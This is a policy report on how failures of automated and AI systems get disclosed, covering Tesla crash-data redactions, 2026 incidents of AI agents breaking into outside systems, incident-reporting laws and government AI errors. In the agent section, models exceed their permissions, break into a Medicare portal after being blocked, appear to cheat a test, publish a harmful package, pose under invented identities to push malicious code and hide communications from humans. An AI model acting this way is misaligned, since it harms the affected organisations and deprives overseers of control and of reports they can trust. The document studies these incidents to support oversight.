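The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June of that year, mostly cut paperwork. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they know different things about it, and a company with nothing to report no longer has to file a monthly form. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the changes keep the safety benefits and reduce unnecessary burdens. That is mostly convincing, but companies also no longer have to report some useful information. The amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold for minor crashes of automated cars. It also stopped requiring a report when a car with driver assistance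 had to be towed but nobody went to hospital and no airbag opened. Such crashes could often have caused a serious injury if the angle of impact had been slightly different.

The amended order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA has said it will propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq.

### The blacked-out narratives

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential as business information: the software version, whether the car was in the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA decided that nothing else on the form could qualify, largely because police records already make such facts widely available. It also told companies to claim confidentiality only for the specific words that need protection.

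*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had blacked out 99.9% of its narratives on driver-assistance crashes as confidential. By September 2026, Tesla had reported nearly 4,000 such crashes, about 85% of the industry's total. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. This makes it doubtful that every crash narrative contains a trade secret, though some of Tesla's may include details that a rival could use.

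Some crash narratives that Tesla had kept confidential later became public, and they show what redaction can hide. In May 2026, descriptions of its robotaxi crashes appeared in NHTSA's data. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a remote employee was driving in at least two of the crashes, including one in which the car went up a kerb and into a metal fence. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, later counted five such crashes. In two of them, Tesla had not marked a remote driver in the form's field for it, so a researcher without the narrative would have attributed the remote driver's mistake to the software.

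The robotaxi crash narratives are public, but Tesla still redacts the narratives in its driver-assistance file. In September 2026, test versions of its Cybercab, a car built for robotaxi service, had four crashes with employees at the wheel, and two people were hurt. These crashes belong in the driver-assistance file, and Tesla withheld all four narratives, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

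Tesla chooses to claim that its crash narratives are confidential, but the government allows such claims and enforces them. Once Tesla has properly filed a claim, the law bars NHTSA from releasing the text until the agency's chief counsel has ruled on it. NHTSA can still read and act on every narrative, but other car makers and the public cannot see the text. The agency could reject claims that cover a whole narrative when only a few words are sensitive. It is separately investigating how Tesla reports its crashes, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*.

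The secrecy is limited because the government does not stop others from describing the same crashes. Lambert's news site, Electrek, compares the city, vehicle, speed and time in each redacted report with local news, and has matched some of them to fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more matches in November. This method can show that a system was on when somebody died, but not which software version the car was running. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a later update fixed the fault, or even whether the car was using Autopilot or the more ambitious Full Self-Driving.

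### What a researcher can calculate

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). We can't tell from these counts alone whether its cars became more dangerous. If Waymo drove three times as far in 2025 as in 2024, the risk per mile hardly changed, and if it drove five times as far, the risk fell. A crash rate is usually the number of crashes per mile driven, but NHTSA does not require companies to report their miles or even the size of their fleets.

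Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, so outsiders can estimate a crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) divides the number of crashes Waymo reported in four cities by an estimated 100 to 130 million miles driven there without a human driver. This gives 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles, which implies about 630 crashes. The table compares this rate with what can be estimated from public records for Tesla and Xiaomi.

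| Cars | Crashes on record | Distance driven | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis, four cities | About 630 | About 116 million miles | About 5.4 per million miles |
| Tesla robotaxis with nobody in charge on board | 24 | Nearly 2 million miles | About 12 per million miles |
| Tesla cars with driver assistance | Nearly 4,000 | No figure that outsiders can audit | Unverifiable |
| Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance | No official count | None published; nearly 340,000 cars sold by August 2025 | None |

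A researcher could calculate a fatal crash rate for the SU7 from at least one crash among 340,000 cars, but it would mean very little, because many of the cars were new and nobody outside the company knows how far they had travelled with the system on. The crash count is also only a minimum, because it comes from news reports. If reporters had missed nine out of ten crashes, the public record would not show it.

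The Tesla robotaxi figure is better but still weak. With only 24 crashes, chance alone could put the underlying rate anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million miles. NHTSA's file lists 43 robotaxi crashes, but 19 of them happened with a safety monitor in the car. Tesla's own safety report gives 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October 2026, which leaves out trips with monitors, so dividing all 43 crashes by that mileage gives a misleadingly high rate of 14 per million miles. The comparison with Waymo is also unfair, since Tesla's robotaxis had a median speed of one mile an hour just before their crashes and none of the crashes was on a motorway.

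The federal file is still useful for checking a company's claims. Tesla says in its safety report that nobody was injured in its driverless miles. Motorhead's reading of the federal data includes a driverless crash after which someone needed hospital treatment. The two may define injuries or driverless trips differently, but the public can see the conflict and ask about it.

Changes to the reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that Waymo's incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The miles driven grew by a factor of 3.3, so total incidents nearly doubled. But NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage halfway through 2025, so part of the fall in the rate may come from scrapes that no longer had to be reported.

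Ranking car makers by reported crashes also penalises those that detect more of their crashes. A Tesla can automatically report a crash to the company, while some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Tesla's 85% share of the driver-assistance reports therefore reflects its better data collection as well as how much its customers use the system and how often it fails. Crash totals are also weak evidence of fault. Of Waymo's 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

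Researchers can learn some things by comparing kinds of crashes, even without knowing how many miles the cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the federal reports on automated cars with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle collisions made up a much smaller share of the automated cars' crashes, and in rear-end collisions the automated car rarely hit the vehicle in front. Automated cars' crashes also looked less severe, but about 42% of that difference arose because some of the cars had nobody inside to be hurt. This method cannot show which group crashes more often, but it needs only a few basic facts about each crash, which Chinese regulators could publish without revealing any company's software.

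## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, and who disclosed them

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. The victim of such a break-in may not notice it, and the public mostly found out because a developer searched its own records and chose to publish what it found.

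### How each case became public

*Deviant Machines*, a Georgetown University study (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), collects 18 incidents in which AI agents broke a rule set for them. It groups the incidents into 16 entries, 11 of which rest mainly on the developer's own account. The table gives the dates of the main cases in which agents reached real systems or people.

| Case | Event (2026) | Discovery | Notice to a government | Publication | Who spoke first |
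|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Not known | 16 July | The victim |
| Medicare portal, Australia | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The prime minister |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Not known | 30 July | The developer |
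| Anthropic's fourth case | Not known | Anthropic, after 30 July | Not known | 9 September | The developer |
| UK government tests | 25–28 July | The testers | The tester was a government body | July | The tester |

The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta reportedly disclosed a case as well. Google reportedly confirmed one only after journalists had written about it, which would make it the only one of these cases that the press exposed first.

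Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found the July intrusion itself, though its security software had picked up early signs of the attack and failed to alert the staff on call. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were responsible, and said so the next day. The announcement led OpenAI to review its past training and test runs, and it found the Medicare breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The victim of that breach had not detected it.

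An OpenAI team noticed agents misbehaving in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare breach and six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company's response was inadequate. It isn't clear that the same fault caused all three incidents. Still, near-miss reporting is meant to catch early warnings like this one, and nobody outside the company heard about it.

Several parties investigated the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders can compare their explanations. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test they were taking. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed most of the agents' participation to curiosity about how the test was scored. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the test also checked their method. Each explanation points to a different fix, and a reader who had only OpenAI's report would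 not know that the agents' motives were still in question.

Anthropic's cases had much less outside scrutiny, and METR was still reviewing them when Lemieux and Abouzeid wrote. Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during security exercises that a partner had built. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In the most serious case, a model published a harmful software package that 15 computers installed. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases. In July the company described the incidents mainly as an operational failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself publicly within six weeks, but its first report shows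 that a developer can describe what happened correctly and still misjudge the cause.

Outsiders can sometimes find such cases without a company's help, but only when an agent leaves traces in records they can read. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, searched the records of a website-scanning service and found three occasions between late May and late June when agents probed public data providers for weaknesses. None of the attempts succeeded, and Transluce could link two of them to OpenAI's agents.

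The public record probably leaves out most incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. That is several times the number in Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection, which covers all developers. Most of those organisations have evidently not publicised the notices they received.

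### The Medicare breach

In June an internal OpenAI agent was researching health spending when a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent broke into the site, which provides spending statistics to researchers, and retrieved data that was not public. The site held aggregate figures, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

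The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the last 14 to make it public. These dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day timeline.

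OpenAI reported the breach at 2.42 am on 10 September, by email to an address that takes security tips from the public. It had better ways to reach the government. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Altman may not have known about the breach by then, although OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August.

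Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. By then the flaw had been open for almost three months since the agent used it, and anyone else who found it could have used it too.

News of the breach spread slowly through the government. Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, learned of it on 17 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia had treated the breach as an ordinary security flaw of "low" impact, and its head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, had concentrated on checking and containing it. That was sensible for the website, but it meant the government's AI safety specialists were among the last officials to hear. One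 of the minister's staff suggested briefing the institute soon because people would ask when it had been informed.

McDonald's text message of 18 September is the closest the case comes to suppression. Earlier that day, ministerial staff had noticed that OpenAI was promising to publish some incidents within six business days, and worried that it might announce this one. McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to put nothing in the public domain "without mutual agreement". Such an agreement would have given the government an indefinite veto. The message does not show that OpenAI agreed, and six days later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach himself.

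Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The emails support her account, since staff were still checking the site's logs on 18 September. Albanese made his announcement two days after the briefing. But OpenAI later gave the same reason for its own delay, which Albanese had called "way too long". The government's delay is easier to justify, because it had taken the site offline before most of that delay, whereas OpenAI knew about an open flaw for about four weeks without telling the one organisation that could close it.

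The government's first public account was also too reassuring. Albanese said that the agent might have interacted with three other websites, and Marles told reporters that those interactions appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the three websites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute just before it turned to Medicare. Transluce separately found an agent probing the institute. Ministers may have repeated what they knew at the time. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites.

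### What the hearing and the review added

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected. He said it had learned it was better to inform them even with partial information.

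Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Finding such cases is also expensive, so a company could save a lot of money by not looking for them. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, in a review that goes back to November 2025.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none. The committee had no independent way to check this. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged they could currently decide whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to.

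The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) meanwhile led a rapid review of the incident with several other agencies. The public can read PM&C's *Terms of Reference* and, since 10 November, the review's 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. The government has not published the findings. Albanese suggested that the reason was national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

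That reason could justify withholding parts of the review, such as a description of weaknesses in other government websites, but it is less convincing for the whole report. In September Albanese had promised an investigation into why Australia's security agencies did not detect the breach, and a general answer would be useful to other governments without helping an attacker. Some of the officials who ran the review came from the agencies whose performance was in question, including Services Australia. Without the findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the recommendations address failures in the government as well as at OpenAI.

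### The British government's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, published an account of misbehaviour by AI agents in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks when given internet access. In ten of these tests, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real systems or people. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

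The results were unwelcome to several parties. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the institute needs Anthropic's cooperation to test the company's models properly. The institute also had to admit that it had put members of the public at risk and that some of its instructions to the agents contained errors. It said the errors did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions acted the same way.

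| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 |
| All others | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19 |

The British report is more useful than the companies' disclosures because it gives the total number of runs, and it is the only report in Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection that does. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be between about 4% and 14%. OpenAI warned that its own reports shouldn't be taken to indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

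The 8% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the institute switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. The table also doesn't show the share of runs in which each model misbehaved, since one run could contain several actions. But another laboratory could repeat the tests under the same conditions and compare its results, which it cannot do with a company's list of selected incidents.

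*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) dates the institute's report to July, which would place it within three days of the last run. CAISI, its American counterpart, had stopped publishing its assessments the month before. The British report gave the models, the counts and the general nature of the behaviour, and those facts seem unlikely to help an attacker.

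### Whether Chinese developers disclosed similar events

Alibaba's paper on its ROME agent, which opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency without instructions, is the clearest Chinese counterpart to the American cases. As in those cases, an agent exceeded its permissions during training and the developer published this. But the paper dates from late 2025 and describes no break-in at another organisation.

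Lemieux and Abouzeid list no Chinese developer. They chose cases by following disclosures up to the end of September and left out incidents known only from the press. A report in Chinese that attracted little attention abroad could easily be missing, so the list does not prove that Chinese companies disclosed nothing in 2026.

Even if the companies disclosed nothing, there could be several explanations. Their agents may have behaved better, or had less access to the internet during training. The companies may not have searched their records, and OpenAI's costs suggest how much a thorough search requires. They may also have found incidents and reported them only to the authorities, since China's reporting rules do not require publication. If the damage fell below the reporting thresholds, they may have told nobody.

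Censors in China cannot silence foreign victims, but those victims may not notice a break-in or know whose agent was responsible. In the Medicare case, the Australian government did not detect a break-in at its own website. Hugging Face could not work out whose agent was responsible for its incident without OpenAI. A lack of disclosures from an American developer doesn't show that it has had no incidents either, because the public usually can't tell whether the company has looked for them.

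### What the reporting laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act already applied when the 2026 incidents happened. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
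|---|---|---|---|
| Events that count | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Largely follows California's wording | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
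| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What outsiders see | Individual reports are exempt from the public-records law; an anonymised summary each year from 2027 | A yearly report from the office | No duty to publish reports; officials must protect confidential information |

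The Medicare breach would probably not have counted under any of them. It injured nobody and did little damage. California's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agent did get round the website's defences, but California's provision on deception covers only a model that deceives its own developer.

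The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. Lemieux and Abouzeid class the agents' communications as hidden from humans, and a lawyer could argue that hiding them deceived OpenAI. But messages that nobody was watching are not necessarily deceptive, and California would also require evidence that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. In Europe, the voluntary code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and an internal research model carried out the main attack. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so whether the European rules apply might depend on which model did what.

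The British tests and Anthropic's four cases fall further outside the rules, because the harm was small or people prevented it. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU laws which found that neither requires developers to report near misses. Neither law adds up related incidents that are individually too small to count. OpenAI's agents affected more than 100 organisations, which is surely important, but each case could fall below the threshold, and the laws would not consider the total.

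If the state laws had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's deadline or 27 August under California's, counting from 12 August, instead of waiting until 10 September. But the report would have gone to state officials. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to inform a foreign victim, though it lets California share reports with the US federal government. The channel for AI incidents that the US and China announced in September would not have helped Australia either.

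Safety researchers would learn very little from these systems. California's yearly summary might show that deception was becoming more common, but reproducing a failure requires knowing which model failed and under what conditions, details that the voluntary reports of 2026 often included. Confidentiality may make companies more candid about their mistakes. But unless the recipient of the reports sends out anonymised warnings, as the American aviation system does, a company could comply with the law without any other developer learning of the fault.

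The laws also put the duty to report on developers, although Hugging Face knew about the July intrusion before OpenAI did. California does let the public submit reports. As an example of why this helps, Wei and Heim cite a US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% filed by others. In incidents involving AI agents, the victim's logs and the developer's records may each contain part of the explanation.

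Australia is considering a broader duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour (actions by a system that its developer or user did not intend) and of cyber incidents involving agents. The review also suggested protections for people who report near misses, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. A reporting duty like this would probably have covered the Medicare breach, even though the harm was minor.

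The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties and test models independently. It has not yet settled the details, including how long companies will have to report.

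## Failures of AI that governments themselves use

In the agent incidents of 2026, the developer and the victim each had some of the records, and outside evaluators sometimes saw them too. When a government department runs a system itself, it usually holds nearly all the evidence of a failure and may also be to blame for it. It can classify the evidence, claim legal privilege over it, or not mention it.

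### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship and had aircraft in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The public learned of this on 18 September from a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

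The error began when a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications). The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out, so the chatbot's guess looked like checked intelligence.

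CNN had four anonymous sources, but not all of them supported every part of its story. The table is based on three summaries of CNN's story: Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US forces moved to intercept the ship because of the report | Four sources |
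| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
| The ship's name, the exact date, the real cargo, the AI tool | Not public |

One source said the report "almost started a war". That is an opinion about what China would have done, and Perfil notes that there is too little public evidence to judge it.

The summaries also differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express says the analyst fed it in, while Ynet describes a system that combined public sources with intelligence held in government databases. A chatbot that could search classified databases was probably a government tool, but if the analyst pasted intercepts into a commercial product, that was a serious security breach as well as a mistake. CNN could not establish which kind of tool was used.

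The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, citing "operational security" and policy. The official neither confirmed nor denied the incident, so the public knows of it only through a leak. Nobody has produced an order to hide the error, and armed forces routinely keep quiet about operations they call off, so officials would probably have stayed silent whether or not they were embarrassed.

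### What classification keeps from developers and researchers

To find out why a chatbot misread a manifest, an engineer would want the exact prompt, the documents the chatbot was given, its full answer and the model version. In the ship case, the documents included signals intelligence, and the answer was based on it. Even if some of the developer's staff were cleared to see this material, they could not pass the details to the colleagues who train the public version.

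The developer may not know that its model was involved in a failure. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said that Osiris, a chatbot for thousands of intelligence analysts, used several commercial models, but he would not name the suppliers (Fortune, 2024). Osiris was public, but most of the intelligence agencies' experiments with generative AI were secret.

This affects civilians because government tools are often closely related to commercial ones. A former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick". If that is right, a model that mistakes ordinary cargo for weapons parts at a military command could make a similar mistake for a customs office or a shipping insurer, and neither would have been warned.

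Outside researchers also need to know how often such errors happen. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. If even one prompt in a million produced a serious error that reached a commander, there would have been dozens of such errors. No public figure exists for the real rate, and researchers can't estimate it from press reports because the errors that leak are likely to be the most dramatic ones. The classified benchmark the US government uses to select new models for review creates a similar gap.

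Much of what went wrong with the ship has little to do with secret material, though. Researchers have known for years that chatbots invent facts. It is more useful to know that an analyst could turn a chatbot's answer into an official-looking report and circulate it across the military before anyone caught the mistake. Officials told CNN that the military has no single standard for checking what AI tools produce. The Pentagon could have described this failure to every other user of such tools without naming the ship or revealing an intercept, and researchers could have tested models on invented manifests.

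### The school in Minab

A much deadlier failure happened on the first day of the same war, when US air strikes on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

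It isn't clear how much of the blame belongs to AI. According to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, CNN reported that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, people might have chosen the same target without AI. But the software may have made old data look current, or produced targets faster than anyone could check them. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, so other armed forces that use AI to select targets would want to know which one the investigators found.

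The investigation began in March, and officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. In October 2026, anonymous sources said that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold the report until at least after the November congressional elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. No final decision had been made. If officials delayed the report because of the election, that would be suppression, even if they eventually published all of it.

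### British police facial recognition

British police can search for a suspect by comparing a photograph with millions of custody pictures in the Police National Database. The software scores each picture by how closely it resembles the suspect and returns those above a threshold. A lower threshold produces more leads but also more innocent lookalikes.

The National Physical Laboratory, a government-owned measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office published the results in December 2025, including the false positive rate, which is how often a search for someone not in the database still returns a match. At one of the lower thresholds, the rates were:

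| Person in the photograph | False positive rate | Per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The figures do not mean that police arrested one black woman in ten by mistake, because officers are supposed to check each match by eye and most real searches may be for people who are in the database. But a wrong match can make an innocent person a suspect, and the person checking it is looking at a face that the software picked out for its resemblance.

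Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. Days after the Home Office published the results, The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported on internal police documents. They showed that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were losing leads, because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the order the following month.

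There was a case for reversing it, since some of the lost matches would have identified offenders. But the public had no say in the trade-off, and the people most likely to be wrongly matched did not know the trade-off existed. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, said officials had not told it about the bias despite regular contact. A defence lawyer whose client had become a suspect through such a match could not have cited the test either.

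The Home Office published the error rates itself, but the delay of about 15 months came to light only because a newspaper obtained internal documents. Without them, the ministry would have seemed to disclose the problem soon after finding it, along with news that it had bought a replacement algorithm. Operational secrecy is a poor excuse for the delay, because criminals can't use an error rate for black women to avoid detection. The case is closer to suppression than to ordinary slowness, because officials had a finished test and changed policy twice in response to it without telling the regulator.

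### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. It began in 2015 and involved no machine learning. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income during that time. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, treats the resulting A$1,000 a fortnight as income she failed to report while on benefits, and issues a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to. She then has to disprove the debt, perhaps by finding payslips from several years ago.

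People who received such demands complained publicly from late 2016, and journalists explained the calculation within weeks, so the government could not hide that it was unreliable. The government could still conceal that its own lawyers had doubted from the start that the scheme was legal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that the scheme's proposed method of averaging income was inconsistent with the law. The proposal put to cabinet in early 2015 nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was needed. The commission also found that when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials withheld the 2014 advice and misled his office about the legal position. The Ombudsman criticised how the scheme treated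 people but did not find it unlawful, and the government then cited his report to defend the scheme.

Officials also avoided creating records that would have forced them to act. In 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, concluded in a draft that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government could have appealed to a higher level, where a ruling would normally have been public. Instead it accepted the losses and kept sending the same kind of demand to other people.

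A court case ended the scheme. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. A judge later found that the scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The concession came nearly five years after the first legal advice and didn't show who had known what. The government also refused to give its legal advice to a Senate inquiry. Those facts came out only after a new government set up the Royal Commission in late 2022, with the power to compel officials to produce documents and answer questions under oath.

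Protecting candour between officials and their lawyers is a fair reason to keep legal advice from the public, but not from an ombudsman investigating the same question. The commission also recommended that Parliament repeal the exemption for cabinet documents in the freedom of information law. The government rejected that proposal but accepted the commission's other recommendations, at least in principle.

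### Cleared inspectors and delayed release

The argument for operational secrecy is much stronger for the Chinese ship than for either civilian case. The analyst's material could show China which communications the United States intercepts. Naming the chatbot might help an enemy deceive it, for example by wording a manifest in a way the model is known to misread. If commanders had to explain every cancelled operation in public, they would reveal a good deal about how they plan operations.

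Inspectors with security clearances could examine the failure without exposing any of this. Every large US department has an inspector general, an internal watchdog whose staff can hold such clearances. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the ship and Minab cases, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also wanted more of the findings made public. The article adds that their request covered any similar incidents that had not yet come to light. This may be its most important part, since CNN's source said there were others.

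Inspectors general can already review military operations and publish their findings with the sensitive parts removed. In *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, Brest (2026) reported in June that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency would review the war. A month earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had published a redacted evaluation of the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, could still quote it in detail in a letter to Hegseth.

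The inspectors may not be independent enough. In a letter of November 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected to Hegseth's overhaul of the inspector general's office and quoted experts who called it "a coordinated assault on oversight". The Democrats are his political opponents, but an inspector whose office the defence secretary can reorganise is in a weak position to criticise him. Inspectors also need to search the files themselves. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman had the authority to investigate but still reached a reassuring conclusion from what officials chose to give him. Someone must also pass the inspectors' technical findings to the developer, or the fault in the model will remain.

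Delayed release would have met most of the remaining concerns about the ship. Once officials had cancelled the boarding, the plan no longer needed protection. They could have published a short account of the error within a few months and kept the intercepts secret for decades. A delay is easier to defend if officials set its length in advance and tie it to a security reason, such as the end of an operation, rather than to an election, as was reportedly planned for the Minab report.

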